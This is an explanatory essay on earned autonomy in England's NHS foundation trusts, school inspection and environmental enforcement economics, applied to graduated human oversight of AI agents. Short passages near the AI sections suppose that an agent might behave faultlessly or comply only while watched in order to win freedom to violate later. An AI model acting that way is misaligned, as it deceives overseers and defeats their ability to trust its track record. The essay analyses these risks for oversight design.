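# Earned autonomy in public services and what it suggests for graduated oversight of AI

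## What earned autonomy is and where it has been tried

Earned autonomy means giving an organisation that performs well more freedom to make its own decisions, less scrutiny from its overseer, or both. Governments have applied it to hospitals, schools and universities since about 2001. In 2026 an international group of researchers, officials and company staff proposed the same principle for AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in software or the physical world.

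In a current example from England's National Health Service (NHS), the trust that runs a children's hospital in Liverpool became an "advanced foundation trust" on 1 June 2026, according to NHS England's *Alder Hey Children’s NHS Foundation Trust*. Trusts are public bodies that provide NHS care, and NHS England, which oversees them, gives this status to those that pass an assessment. An advanced foundation trust may keep the surpluses it has built up since the 2024/25 financial year and reinvest them in capital projects such as new buildings. If its performance slips, officials will generally wait longer before they respond.

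### The four parts of a scheme

Any earned autonomy scheme needs an entry test, the measures and checks that decide who qualifies. NHS England's *Advanced Foundation Trust Programme*, the guide that assessors used for the first applicants, set three thresholds. A trust had to spend two consecutive quarters in the top two segments of the NHS Oversight Framework, which grades trusts nationally by performance. It needed a "good" or "outstanding" leadership rating from the Care Quality Commission, the health and care inspectorate, and no "inadequate" rating at any site or service. Its board also needed a capability rating of at least amber-green.

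Meeting those thresholds only allowed a trust to apply, and it also needed the support of its regional NHS office and the local body that plans and pays for care. The board then certified in writing that the trust met a longer list of criteria. Assessors read the board's papers and risk registers, sat in on its meetings and interviewed the inspectorate, and senior officials questioned the board face to face.

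An earned autonomy scheme must also set out which controls it will relax. Besides the freedom to reinvest, NHS England offers advanced trusts lighter annual planning. Regional officials still agree each plan with the trust, but they do not reopen it unless a significant problem appears or the trust drifts from the plan over a longer period. According to the guide for applicants, if an advanced trust falls from segment 1 to segment 3, officials will usually give it extra time before they ask for more assurance, watch it more closely or intervene.

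Advanced trusts still face some checks after oversight is relaxed. They stay in the oversight framework and the public league tables. They report every month on how they expect to use their financial freedoms, go through an annual review, and must warn officials early of serious trouble. Officials step in much sooner if there is a significant failure in the quality of care or a large departure from the financial plan.

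The last part is withdrawal, which means taking back some or all of the autonomy after performance falls or trust is broken. In NHS England's *Application for advanced foundation trust status* (2026), a letter approving a community health trust in London, officials reminded the board that the status "will not be static". They will review it every five years, or earlier if delivery or capability deteriorates materially and keeps deteriorating. Advanced status is a designation that officials can remove, but the older foundation trust status is a legal form, and nobody can currently turn a foundation trust back into an ordinary trust. A bill would let the health secretary do so in cases of serious failure, according to the government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026).

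### Operating freedom and scrutiny

Advanced status combines more operating freedom with less scrutiny, though a government can grant each separately. Operating freedom is what an organisation or agent may do without asking permission, such as borrowing, hiring or sending a payment. Scrutiny is how closely and how often an overseer checks the results.

The 2026 NHS rules give some trusts more operating freedom without lighter oversight. Any trust in the top two segments may spend up to £100 million of its own capital without submitting a business case for approval, but a trust without advanced status gets no extra time to fix its problems and no lighter planning round. English schools had the reverse arrangement. From 2012 to 2020, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, did not routinely inspect schools it had judged outstanding, but the exemption gave head teachers no new powers.

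The two kinds of relaxation carry different risks. If a hospital with more freedom to invest makes an expensive mistake, its regulator can still see it. A school that no inspector visits can decline for years before anyone outside notices, as some of the exempt schools did. An overseer can also relax one kind of control while tightening the other. The NHS scheme does this in a small way, because a trust that gains the freedom to spend its surpluses must also start reporting each month how it will spend them.

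### From star ratings to advanced foundation trusts

In the NHS, earned autonomy dates from the NHS Plan of July 2000, which promised local organisations greater autonomy as a reward. The health secretary, Alan Milburn, later told Parliament that bolder proposals could be traced back to that promise (Hansard, 2002). In a speech in April 2001, he announced that "greater autonomy for local NHS services will be earned" (Milburn, 2001). The best performers would get lighter oversight, with less frequent monitoring and fewer inspections. They would also get more discretion, including the freedom to develop investment programmes without prior approval and keep more of the money from selling land.

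To reward the best performers, the government needed a way to rank them. That September it published its first ratings, which gave each general hospital trust between zero and three stars for its delivery of national targets and its overall performance. Critics called the system unreliable, and the Health Foundation's *Performance ratings for acute trusts* notes that it missed some trusts that had problems. The top trusts nevertheless gained ten new freedoms, including the right to set up spin-off companies, as Public Finance's *Top trusts given trading freedoms* (2001) reported. Specialist trusts that received just two stars in 2002 could start capital projects of up to £8 million without approval of the business case, according to the trade magazine HSJ (2004).

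In 2002 Milburn went further and proposed letting three-star trusts apply for "foundation" status, which would free them from central performance management. Public Finance's *Milburn promises freedom for top hospitals* (2002) reported that they would remain subject to a new national inspectorate and to contracts with the local bodies that bought care. Managers liked the offer but doubted it would last. In Public Finance's *Trusts sceptical about NHS freedom* (2002), Nigel Edwards of the NHS Confederation, which speaks for NHS organisations, predicted that politicians would "quickly get nervous". The first ten foundation trusts started work in 2004, and by 2012 the regulator listed 145.

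Other services adopted similar bargains. In 2005 Virginia passed a law that let its public universities negotiate agreements with the state for more control over matters such as purchasing, building and staffing, in return for commitments on public goals. The English school exemption followed in 2012.

The NHS returned to the idea in its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025. NHS England nominated eight candidates that November, and National Health Executive's *NHS England confirms six trusts for Advanced Foundation Trust status* lists the first six approvals, which include mental health and community trusts as well as hospitals. Pownall (2026), in *The Christie granted advanced foundation trust status*, reported on 2 December that a specialist cancer centre in the second wave had also been approved.

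Officials justify the revival by saying that earned autonomy drove substantial improvements in the 2000s, but only trusts that were already top performers could apply for foundation status, so their good results afterwards are weak evidence that autonomy caused the improvements. NHS England also says it has learned from the original programme, particularly from Mid Staffordshire, a foundation trust whose patients suffered appalling failures of care. It wants every trust to hold advanced status by 2035. If that happens, the status will work more like a licence that any competent trust should hold and a few may lose than a mark of the best trusts.

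### Why governments offer the bargain

One motive for earned autonomy is to save inspection effort. An inspectorate has a limited number of inspectors, and the time they spend in strong schools leaves less for weak ones. This was the main reason for the Ofsted exemption.

Governments also want to reward performance, so that organisations outside the scheme try to get in. Milburn promoted the star ratings this way, and the ministers behind the 2026 bill still talk of "rewarding and incentivising good performance". The University of Birmingham's *An informed decision?* records the standard complaint that this creates an uneven playing field and threatens the "national" part of a national health service.

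There is also some doubt about how much the current scheme rewards trusts. In December 2025, HSJ's *Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* reported that NHS England's interim finance chief had admitted it was "hard to see" how the NHS could provide real benefits to advanced trusts. The final rules kept the financial terms that officials had put out to consultation the month before. Every trust in the top two segments gets the £100 million freedom, so the main financial privilege of advanced status is the right to reinvest old surpluses, which is worth little to a trust that has none.

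The remaining motive is to free capable managers from interference. Trusts told NHS England that performance management and new requests from the centre were taking up their leaders' time. Wes Streeting, as health secretary, said that trusts that manage their money well, innovate and deliver for patients will get "the space to lead" (quoted in Clinical Services Journal's *Top NHS Trusts given new powers to improve care*).

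These motives are easy to announce together, but they call for different entry tests. If autonomy is a prize, recent results are a fair way to award it. If the aim is to save inspectors' time, the overseer has to predict which organisations will keep performing well with less inspection. If the aim is to free able managers, the overseer has to measure ability, which results show only roughly. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, presses this last point in *Reinventing FTs and creating IHOs*. Circumstances beyond a board's control can give a capable board a terrible year or make a weak one look good, so it is risky to grant autonomy on the strength of recent scores. NHS Providers would treat autonomy as a way of running services well, and would give it to boards that show they can lead and manage risk.

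The argument for autonomy that trusts cannot lose after one bad year is a good one, even though trusts would obviously benefit from it. NHS England has accepted part of the argument by adding a capability rating to the performance thresholds, but a well-led trust in the third segment still cannot apply.

### Who could earn autonomy in AI

The proposal to extend earned autonomy to AI comes from a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and the tenth is about human oversight.

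As AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve every step, so Bengio and colleagues recommend human decisions at defined points. An overseer chooses these points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Between them, people can monitor the agent as it runs, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help them check. Where agents prove reliable, the overseer can relax the approval requirements, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The result is graduated oversight, in which each stage is lighter than the last and is reached by meeting set conditions.

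The motive here is closest to the school inspectorate's, since human attention is scarce and has to go where it does the most good. Agents also raise a problem that the companion report calls approval fatigue. People who see one confirmation prompt after another start to approve them without reading, so the prompts no longer work as a check. Asking for fewer approvals could therefore lead people to consider the remaining ones more carefully.

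Bengio and colleagues advise developers of AI agents to use performance data when deciding which approvals to drop, but they acknowledge that regulation has yet to catch up with autonomy earned in this way. Their companion report covers agents that malfunction or are misused or hijacked, but not agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue the wrong goals. This is a large omission for earned autonomy, which relies on track records, because such an agent might behave faultlessly until it had the freedom to do otherwise.

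In AI, earned autonomy could be granted to two quite different things. One is the agent itself, a piece of software. Its overseer is usually the deployer, the business or public body that puts it to work. The agent's operating freedom might be permission to pay invoices below a certain sum without asking, and scrutiny would be the number of those payments that a person later checks. The companion report covers freedom under "least privilege", which limits an agent to the access its current task requires, and scrutiny under "auditability", which means keeping records from which a reviewer can reconstruct what the agent did.

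The other candidate for earned autonomy is the AI developer, a company that trains and releases AI models. The overseer would be a government or an outside evaluator acting with the government's authority. Operating freedom might mean releasing a new model without prior approval, and scrutiny would mean how often outsiders test the developer's models or examine its safety practices.

Like a hospital trust, an AI developer has a board, managers and a reputation to lose, so an assessor can ask whether the people in charge are competent as well as whether recent results were good. With an agent, the assessor can examine only its behaviour and whatever researchers can learn about its inner workings. An agent can also change overnight, when its developer retrains or replaces the underlying model. Bengio and colleagues want model developers to announce such changes so that others can verify the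 agent's credentials again, and the same reasoning applies to its track record. However, assessors can test an agent on thousands of trial tasks before it starts work, which they could not do with a hospital.

It isn't safe to use a company's record to decide how much autonomy its AI agent should have, or the reverse. A careful company can release a faulty agent, and an agent's record of paying ten thousand invoices correctly is very little evidence of how its maker will handle the next, more capable model.

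## Deciding whether to inspect good performers less

Inspecting good performers less saves inspectors' time, and economists have argued that the prospect of fewer inspections can also improve behaviour. They developed this argument mainly for factories and pollution rules, where inspectors visit each site only occasionally and the law often caps the fine.

In the standard economic account, a firm obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. American enforcement records seemed to contradict this. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that Connecticut officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and that those penalties averaged $221. Fines this rare and small should have deterred almost nobody, yet firms appeared to comply most of the time.

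The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in "Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted" (1988). He supposed that the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record and that firms care which group they are in.

### How a good record deters violations

In each period a firm either complies, at a cost of c, or violates and saves the money. The regulator inspects a firm in the trusted group with probability p1 and a firm in the watched group with a higher probability, p2. Inspections always reveal the truth, and a violator pays a fine, F. (Harrington let the fine differ between groups, but a single fine is enough to show how the model works.)

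If an inspector finds a trusted firm in violation, the firm moves to the watched group for the next period. If an inspector finds a watched firm in compliance, the firm returns to the trusted group with probability u. A firm that is not inspected stays in its group.

A watched firm that violates therefore risks the fine and also gives up its chance of returning to the trusted group. To put a value on that chance, let W1 and W2 be the lifetime costs of always violating, starting from the trusted and the watched group respectively. The gap between them is what trusted status is worth to a violator. A watched firm complies when

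c < p2·F + β·p2·u·(W2 − W1)

where β, the discount factor, is the weight that the firm gives today to a cost that falls one period later. The first term on the right is the ordinary expected fine. The second is the value of regaining trust, multiplied by the chance that an inspector sees the compliance and restores trust, and discounted by one period. Economists call this additional deterrence leverage.

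Suppose p1 is 0.1, p2 is 0.5, F is 100, u is 0.5 and β is 0.95. A firm that always violates can never leave the watched group, where it pays an expected 50 each period, so W2 is 50/(1 − 0.95), or 1,000. In the trusted group, the same firm pays an expected 10 each period and has a one-in-ten chance of moving to the watched group. W1 is therefore 10 + 0.95 × (0.9·W1 + 0.1·W2), and solving for W1 gives about 724.

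Trusted status is worth the difference, about 276. Multiplying that by 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives about 65.5, and adding the expected fine of 50 gives a threshold of about 115.5. The general formula in Friesen's *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001) gives the same figure.

A firm with a compliance cost of 110 will thus comply while it is watched, although its expected fine is only 50. Under uniform inspection it would never comply, because even if an inspector came every period, it would rather pay the fine of 100.

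### Firms that comply only while watched

The same firm violates for as long as it is trusted, because a trusted firm complies only if its cost is below p1·F, which is 10 here. It could stay out of the watched group by complying, but it would then pay its compliance cost of 110 in every period, which is no better than being watched forever.

On average, the firm violates for ten periods before an inspector catches it, then complies for four before it regains trust, so it complies about 29% of the time (4 periods out of 14). If every firm behaved this way, every firm on the regulator's trusted list would be violating.

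Harrington's model does not support the usual argument for lighter inspection under earned autonomy, which is that a good record predicts good conduct. All the firms in the model are identical, so their records do not predict how they will behave. The closely inspected firms comply because doing so can earn them trusted status.

Rewarding good records with fewer inspections can also reduce compliance. In the worked example, the regulator inspects the firm in about 21% of periods. If it inspected every firm at that rate regardless of record, the expected fine would be about 21, and a firm with a compliance cost of 15 would always comply. Under the two-group scheme, that firm complies only 29% of the time. Sorting by record therefore gains some compliance from firms with high compliance costs but loses some from firms with low ones. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond,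 1999) showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs.

Friesen proved that a regulator that wants full compliance gains nothing from the scheme. To make a firm with a cost of 40 comply all the time, the regulator would have to inspect it in at least 40% of periods even while it is in the trusted group, the same minimum as without groups.

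Friesen also found a design that needs fewer inspections if the regulator accepts partial compliance. The regulator doesn't inspect trusted firms, but moves them into the watched group at random and releases them as soon as an inspection finds them compliant. With the fine and discount factor used above, this achieves the same 29% compliance from the firm with a compliance cost of 110 while inspecting it in about 11% of periods instead of 21%. So the deterrence comes mainly from making firms earn their way out of the watched group, and much less from how they enter it. The random design stops working when the regulator wants high compliance.

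Under Harrington's rules, the probability of inspecting a trusted firm, p1, has to stay above zero. If inspectors never visit trusted firms, a firm that reaches the trusted group stays there and never complies again. Ofsted's exemption for outstanding schools came close to this, though complaints, exam results or other warning signs could still prompt an inspection.

People behave roughly as the model predicts, at least in a laboratory. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had 114 students play a version of the game for small sums of money. In the case most like the worked example, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. A perfectly calculating player would never comply while trusted and always comply while watched. The students complied 11% of the time while trusted and 63%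 while watched.

### Evidence from polluting plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a scheme of this kind for air pollution. It designates plants with serious or repeated breaches as high priority violators, which brings more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for fixing the problem. A plant loses the label only when it has resolved every outstanding violation. For example, a Texas oil refinery received the label in 2011 after a leak of benzene and other pollutants. When it had another small release in 2012, it paid double the usual fine. It then made two investments in pollution control and lost the label in 2013.

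*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much this escalation achieves. The data cover more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013 (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018, an earlier version of the study). In an average quarter, inspectors visited 8.5% of compliant plants, 23.4% of ordinary violators and 39.6% of high priority violators.

The researchers used the timing of plants' investments in cleaner equipment to infer how burdensome the plants found investment, fines, inspections and the label. They then simulated a system that fined all violators alike and attached no burden to the label. With total fines held constant, pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep the damage constant instead, fines had to rise by 519%.

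These effects are large, but they only weakly support inspecting good performers less. The simulations changed the fines and the cost of the label but not the inspection policy, so they measure the value of treating bad performers more harshly. The size of the effect also depends on how much plants differ. In the 2018 version, damage rose by only about 21% when the researchers assumed that all plants faced the same costs.

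*Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) bears more directly on whom to inspect. It covers water pollution and hazardous waste in Texas, where the state scores each plant on its own record and each owner on the record of all its plants. Leisten and Vreugdenhil used data on 7,379 plants to simulate an increase in the inspection budget large enough to raise the average plant's chance of an inspection by ten percentage points.

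For owners of several plants, directing the extra visits by each plant's record cut the social cost of pollution by 55.3% compared with ignoring records, and directing them by the owner's record cut it by 76.2%. (The researchers inferred that cost from how the regulator allocates its inspections.) Deterrence accounted for 67.5 points of the larger reduction, because a violation at one plant now brought inspectors to the owner's other plants. The other 8.7 points came from better information about where to look.

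That split supports Harrington's view of records as an incentive more than the common view of them as a forecast. But these simulations added inspections for poor performers without removing any for good ones, so neither study tested the saving that earned autonomy is meant to bring.

A small randomised experiment in Norway gives a reason for caution about that saving. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* found that announcing more frequent audits did not improve compliance, but auditing a firm substantially raised its later compliance. If visits work partly by prompting firms to fix problems, an overseer that stops visiting good performers removes part of what kept them compliant.

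Some researchers doubt that Harrington had much of a puzzle to solve. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) found that in Norway minor violations were common and officials treated them leniently, while serious violations were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, as ordinary theory predicts. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offered another explanation, in which the regulator overlooks violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Suppose obeying each of two rules costs a firm 15, and the largest possible fine for breaking either is 10. The firm will break both and pay 20 in fines. If the regulator offers to ignore one breach in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept because it then pays only 15. High compliance under light enforcement is therefore poor evidence that firms are protecting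 a good record.

### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arrived at a similar practice without assuming that firms only calculate costs. They described an enforcement pyramid in which inspectors start at the broad base, with persuasion and appeals to social responsibility, and move up to tougher sanctions only if persuasion fails. *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) gives the rule of thumb as seeking compliance through the least intrusive response that is possible and acceptable. Valerie Braithwaite says in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) that the regulator should come back down the pyramid once a firm cooperates.

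Responsive regulation starts with leniency partly because many people obey rules out of a belief that it is right, and a regulator that opens with threats can lose their goodwill. The firms in Harrington's model have no such goodwill, so responsive regulation is a better fit than his model for hospitals and schools, where most managers want to do the job well even when nobody is checking.

However, Ayres and Braithwaite argue for responding gently to violations, not for looking for them less often. An inspector who uses persuasion when an organisation acts in good faith and penalties when it doesn't needs to know how the organisation is acting. Their argument therefore gives an overseer good reason to be gentler with a trusted organisation, but a much weaker reason to inspect it less often.

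John Braithwaite has also doubted whether rewards belong in regulation at all. In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), he argued that rewards work well in markets because firms have to compete. He thought punishment was more useful to a regulator, which usually has no competitor, because firms are more likely to treat its rewards as a game to win. Yet his web page on responsive regulation describes a pyramid of supports, added later, that encourages the strongest firms to raise their standards and then pull others up. The two positions are compatible if the support goes towards further improvement, but relief from inspection as a prize for past results is closer to the rewards he warned about.

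### When the assumptions fail

Harrington's result depends on inspections finding violations, harm staying within bounds and firms caring about losing their status. Changing one number at a time in the worked example shows how sensitive the result is.

| Change to the worked example | A trusted firm complies if its cost is below | A watched firm complies if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 115.5 |
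| No fine for violations while trusted | 0 | 131.9 |
| One compliant inspection in ten restores trust, instead of one in two | 10 | 63.1 |
| The firm gives next period's costs half the weight of today's | 10 | 59.1 |
| Inspectors miss half of all violations | 5 | 36.0 |

The second row is close to Harrington's recommendation not to fine trusted firms and to save the maximum fine for watched ones. This widens the gap between the groups and strengthens the incentive to earn trust back, but it leaves trusted firms with no reason to comply. In the last three rows, the firm with a cost of 110 stops complying altogether.

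Missed violations do the most damage because they weaken the fine and also let violators pass as compliant and regain trust. When inspectors miss half of all violations, the firm with a cost of 110 now never complies, yet it still spends 71% of its time in the trusted group, the same as before. An overseer who judged the scheme by how many firms were trusted would therefore notice no difference.

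Official compliance records can be very wrong. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, which estimated that only 3% of the sites officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Self-reports are a poor substitute, since Telle found more violations in on-site audits than in firms' audits of themselves.

Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect, for example by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to sample a dirty one. Heyes showed that more frequent inspections encourage this kind of concealment, while more thorough ones discourage it. This is one of the better arguments for visiting good performers less often, provided the overseer uses some of the time saved to make each visit more thorough.

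Inspectors can also mistakenly find violations that did not happen. Harrington's scheme tolerates some of these errors because firms can earn their way back. Cason and Gangadharan point out the danger of adding a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. Such a group deters very well if inspectors never make mistakes, but if they sometimes do, every firm eventually ends up in it and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. It also matters how fast an overseer withdraws trust, because in the model a violator moves to the watched group by the next period.

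The model measures only how often firms comply, so its assumption about harm is easy to miss. In the worked example, a trusted violator goes undetected for ten periods on average. That delay may be acceptable for late paperwork or a small leak, but not for a fault that is irreversible or could kill people. Friesen suggests that a regulator should aim for nearly full compliance where toxic substances are involved, and at full compliance sorting firms by record has no advantage. An overseer could sensibly check the same organisation less often for repairable faults and just as often as before for irreparable ones.

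Finally, the firm has to care about its status. A firm that expects to close soon has little reason to protect its record, and one with no money has little to fear from fines. Heyes cites evidence that some large American companies put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets for this reason. Trusted status must also be worth having. If advanced foundation trusts gain as little as NHS England's finance chief feared, the prospect of losing that status will do little to keep them performing well.

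Harrington's incentive may not work on an AI agent at all, because the agent pays no fines and, depending on how its developer trained it, may have no stake in keeping its permissions. If it has no stake, the overseer can justify fewer checks only by showing that the agent's record predicts what it will do when nobody is checking. If it does have one, it may behave like the firm with a cost of 110, complying while watched to regain the freedom to violate.

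## Judging what operating freedom will achieve

Lighter inspection can be worthwhile just because it saves inspectors' time, even if the organisation performs no better. The case for operating freedom depends more on results, because a hospital is allowed to invest or hire as it sees fit in the expectation that its managers will use that freedom well. Before granting more freedom, an overseer should want to know whether earlier recipients improved.

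### The government's case

The UK government's 10 Year Health Plan credits earned autonomy with "substantial improvements in the 2000s". NHS England's 2026 policy framework repeats the phrase, and so does NHS Providers, whose members stand to gain operating freedoms. None of them cites a source for it.

Ministers argue in the plan that local staff know best how to improve care, and that constant instruction from Whitehall makes them concentrate on compliance. They say that the governments of the 2000s devolved power and rewarded improvement, that a reorganisation in 2012 undid this, and that the loss contributed to a decline in productivity, quality and innovation. They point out that 70% of people were satisfied with how the NHS was run in 2010, but only 21% in 2024.

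Hospitals improved in the 2000s, with waiting times for planned treatment falling across the country. But the government was also setting national targets and spending more on the NHS, so the improvement alone can't show what autonomy contributed. The UK government's impact statement for the plan (2026) predicts that more autonomy will produce innovations that make care better and more efficient, but it doesn't quantify the benefit, and its discussion of the new foundation trusts cites no evaluation of the old ones.

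The House of Commons health committee found the same gap when it examined foundation trusts in 2008. It complained of a "surprising lack of published evidence" and asked the Department of Health to commission an objective assessment, according to Royal Holloway's *Organisational Autonomy in the National Health Service*.

### Better before and after

Foundation trusts outperformed other trusts, but this is misleading as evidence of the policy's success, because the first ten already had lower costs before they gained the status. *Foundation Trusts in the NHS* (Marini, Miraldo and colleagues, 2007) compared trusts using an index of unit costs in which 100 is the national average for the same mix of patients. In 2004/05, the first ten foundation trusts had costs 8.0 points below those of trusts without the status. In 2000/01, before foundation trusts existed, the same ten had costs 8.8 points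 below the others.

Economists deal with this problem by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period. On these figures, the first ten trusts' cost advantage shrank slightly, so none of that advantage can be attributed to their new status by this method.

That early study covered only one year of the policy. Verzulli, Jacobs and Goddard (2018), in *Autonomy and performance in the public sector*, followed all of England's acute hospital trusts from 2001/2 to 2008/9. The number with foundation status rose from 25 in 2004/5 to 83, about half of the total, in 2008/9. In simplified form, their model is:

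performance = hospital effect + year effect + δ × status + controls

The hospital effect is a constant for each hospital that accounts for lasting advantages such as a strong reputation. The year effect accounts for anything that affected all hospitals in the same year, such as a new national target. Status is 0 until a hospital becomes a foundation trust and 1 from then on. So δ measures how much performance changed after a hospital gained the status, beyond what its usual level and the national trend would predict. The controls include factors such as the number of patients, their ages and the share who arrived as emergencies.

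| Measure | Average | Estimated change with foundation status (δ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, % of spending | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 to +1.0 |
| Unit cost index | 100.4 | +0.4 | −1.4 to +2.2 |
| MRSA infections per 10,000 bed-days | 1.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 to +0.10 |
| Average wait for planned admission, days | 80 | +7.9 | +1.7 to +14.1 |
| Staff who saw a potentially harmful error or near miss in the past month, % | 42.8 | +0.6 | −0.3 to +1.6 |
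| Staff job satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.43 | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Staff intention to leave, 1 to 5 | 2.67 | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.01 |

On five of the seven measures, Verzulli and colleagues found no effect that they could distinguish from chance. (MRSA is a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and hospitals with few infections tend to be well run in other ways.)

The model's results could still be misleading if the hospitals that became foundation trusts had already been improving faster than the rest. The researchers therefore ran a second version that measured these hospitals' lead, relative to 2001/2, both before and after they gained the status. On surplus, the future foundation trusts had pulled ahead by 1.1% of spending before they gained the status, and were ahead by 1.4% afterwards. These figures are too close to tell apart, so the later lead is not evidence that the policy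 succeeded.

Waiting times fell everywhere, but they fell faster at hospitals without foundation status, and allowing for earlier trends did not remove the difference. This is poor evidence that autonomy did harm. The other hospitals started with longer waits, so they had more room to improve and, as the researchers note, more pressure to do so.

The one favourable result is that staff became less inclined to leave. After allowing for earlier trends, the score fell by about 0.05 points on the five-point scale from the second year of foundation status onwards. The researchers call this small, although it is about a third of the standard deviation across hospitals and years. The result is also fragile, because the adjusted estimate leaves out the first 25 foundation trusts, for which the staff survey began too late to show an earlier trend, and is significant only at the 10% level. Even if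 foundation status had no effect, a study of seven unrelated measures would have a roughly even chance of producing at least one result significant at that level.

Two further checks gave similar results. One tested for changes in the year before a hospital gained the status, in case managers had acted early. The other compared foundation trusts only with hospitals that had resembled them beforehand.

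### What the York study could have missed

The confidence intervals show how large a benefit the York researchers could have missed. A cut in unit costs of more than about 1.4% is unlikely. The MRSA estimate is much less precise and is consistent with even a one-eighth fall in the infection rate.

Verzulli and colleagues list other limits. They needed measures that existed for the whole period, so they could not examine patient satisfaction. They could not test whether foundation trusts introduced more new services. They cite examples, but doubt anyone can know whether those hospitals would have made the changes anyway. Their method cannot remove every hidden difference between hospitals that volunteered for the status and those that did not.

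Retained surplus is also an awkward measure, because foundation trusts gained the right not to make a surplus every year. A trust that used its freedom to spend more on patients could therefore score worse. Marini and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that the regulator treated surpluses as a sign of financial strength.

The policy itself caused some of the difficulty. Foundation trusts no longer had to send the centre the financial returns that other trusts did, so the York researchers had to get accounts from each one. Marini and colleagues warned in 2007 that this exemption would severely hamper any later attempt to find out whether the trusts' freedoms worked.

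The findings do not suggest that foundation trusts became worse, so the remaining issue is cost. Verzulli and colleagues cite an early estimate of about £200,000 a year for each trust to run the new governance arrangements, or more than £25 million in total. The government plans to drop the requirement for boards of governors, which should reduce this cost, but in its impact statement it expects trusts and officials to spend time and money on applications and regular reassessments.

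### A prize that managers did not much want

Earned autonomy is supposed to make trusts try harder to win it and do better once they have it. The York study mainly tests the second effect. If the prospect of autonomy had spurred every trust to improve at once, the study's year effects would have absorbed the gain, so the study would not have detected it. The most charitable reading of the government's claim about the 2000s is that this happened.

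A survey from the time counts against it. *Decentralization strategies and provider incentives in healthcare* (2005), by Russell Mannion, Maria Goddard and two co-authors, reports on a questionnaire sent to the chief executives of all 173 acute trusts in England and interviews with senior managers at eight of them. Many managers did not think autonomy was particularly valuable, and the researchers concluded that it was too weak an incentive to improve performance. Some managers said they already had plenty of autonomy, whatever their official rating. Few trusts had foundation status at that point, so the survey is better evidence about how much managers wanted autonomy than about what trusts did with it once they had it.

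Chief executives wanted autonomy to bring them much more distance from central performance monitoring and better access to policymakers, according to *Aligning incentives and motivations in health care* (Mannion, Goddard and Bate, 2007), as summarised in *Decentralisation and Performance* (Exworthy, Frosini and colleagues, 2010). They showed some interest in keeping surpluses to develop services, but little in taking over failing trusts. They did not necessarily want autonomy in order to become more responsive to patients.

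That last finding points to a risk as well as a weak incentive. The 2005 survey found that hospitals' objectives could differ from those of the government and of the local bodies that paid for care, so managers with more freedom might pursue respectable aims that were not the government's.

### Able but unwilling

Trusts that won the freedoms often did not use them. Exworthy, Frosini and Jones (2011), in *Are NHS foundation trusts able and willing to exercise autonomy?*, concluded that foundation trusts were able to act more independently but lacked the will. They drew on research by a Royal Holloway team that interviewed managers and observed meetings in two local areas from 2006 to 2009.

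Managers were cautious for several reasons. They expected the centre to keep interfering, they found the policy and financial rules unclear, and a trust with more freedom also carried more of the risk if a decision went wrong. They also worried about their relationships with other local organisations. In one area of southern England, a single local purchaser supplied 38% of one hospital's revenue and more than 80% of the revenue of two others. Hospitals that depend so heavily on one buyer have good reason not to upset it, however much freedom the government gives them.

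Foundation trusts, for example, could set their own pay and terms for staff, which might have helped them recruit better people. But Verzulli and colleagues report little evidence that trusts left the national contracts, largely because they feared legal challenges over equal pay. Since almost no trusts used this freedom, it is unlikely to have affected patients.

One foundation trust turned down the Royal Holloway researchers. Its director told them that the "headroom for local determination" would stay small as long as politicians directed the NHS. The team instead observed some of the trust's meetings and requested its board minutes under the Freedom of Information Act.

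These findings also affect how to interpret the York results. Some trusts with foundation status behaved as if they were still under central control, while some without it had informal freedom because officials or neighbouring organisations trusted them. Verzulli and colleagues compared trusts by legal status, but the two groups probably differed less than this suggests in how free their managers felt to act.

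### Whether real autonomy was ever granted

A defender of earned autonomy can reply that it never had a proper trial, and Verzulli and colleagues accept that this is possible. There is good evidence for it. *Investigating the governance of NHS Foundation Trusts* (Allen, Wright and colleagues, 2011) studied four foundation trusts between 2007 and 2009 and found that national targets for waiting times and infections still had a very strong influence on them. According to The King's Fund, a health think tank, many leaders kept looking to Whitehall because the regulator, unlike the trust's own governors, could end a chief executive's career. Trust leaders told NHS Providers that boards can use a freedom only if they think it will last, and the later erosion of foundation trusts' freedoms suggests that cautious boards were right.

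However, some trusts did have real autonomy. The King's Fund cites Salford Royal and the Royal Marsden as hospitals that met their targets, balanced their books and rarely faced punitive action from regulators. Anand, Exworthy and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Improved Performance*, found that senior managers increasingly saw autonomy as a good thing, though its effect appeared to depend on whether a trust had the incentives and capacity to respond.

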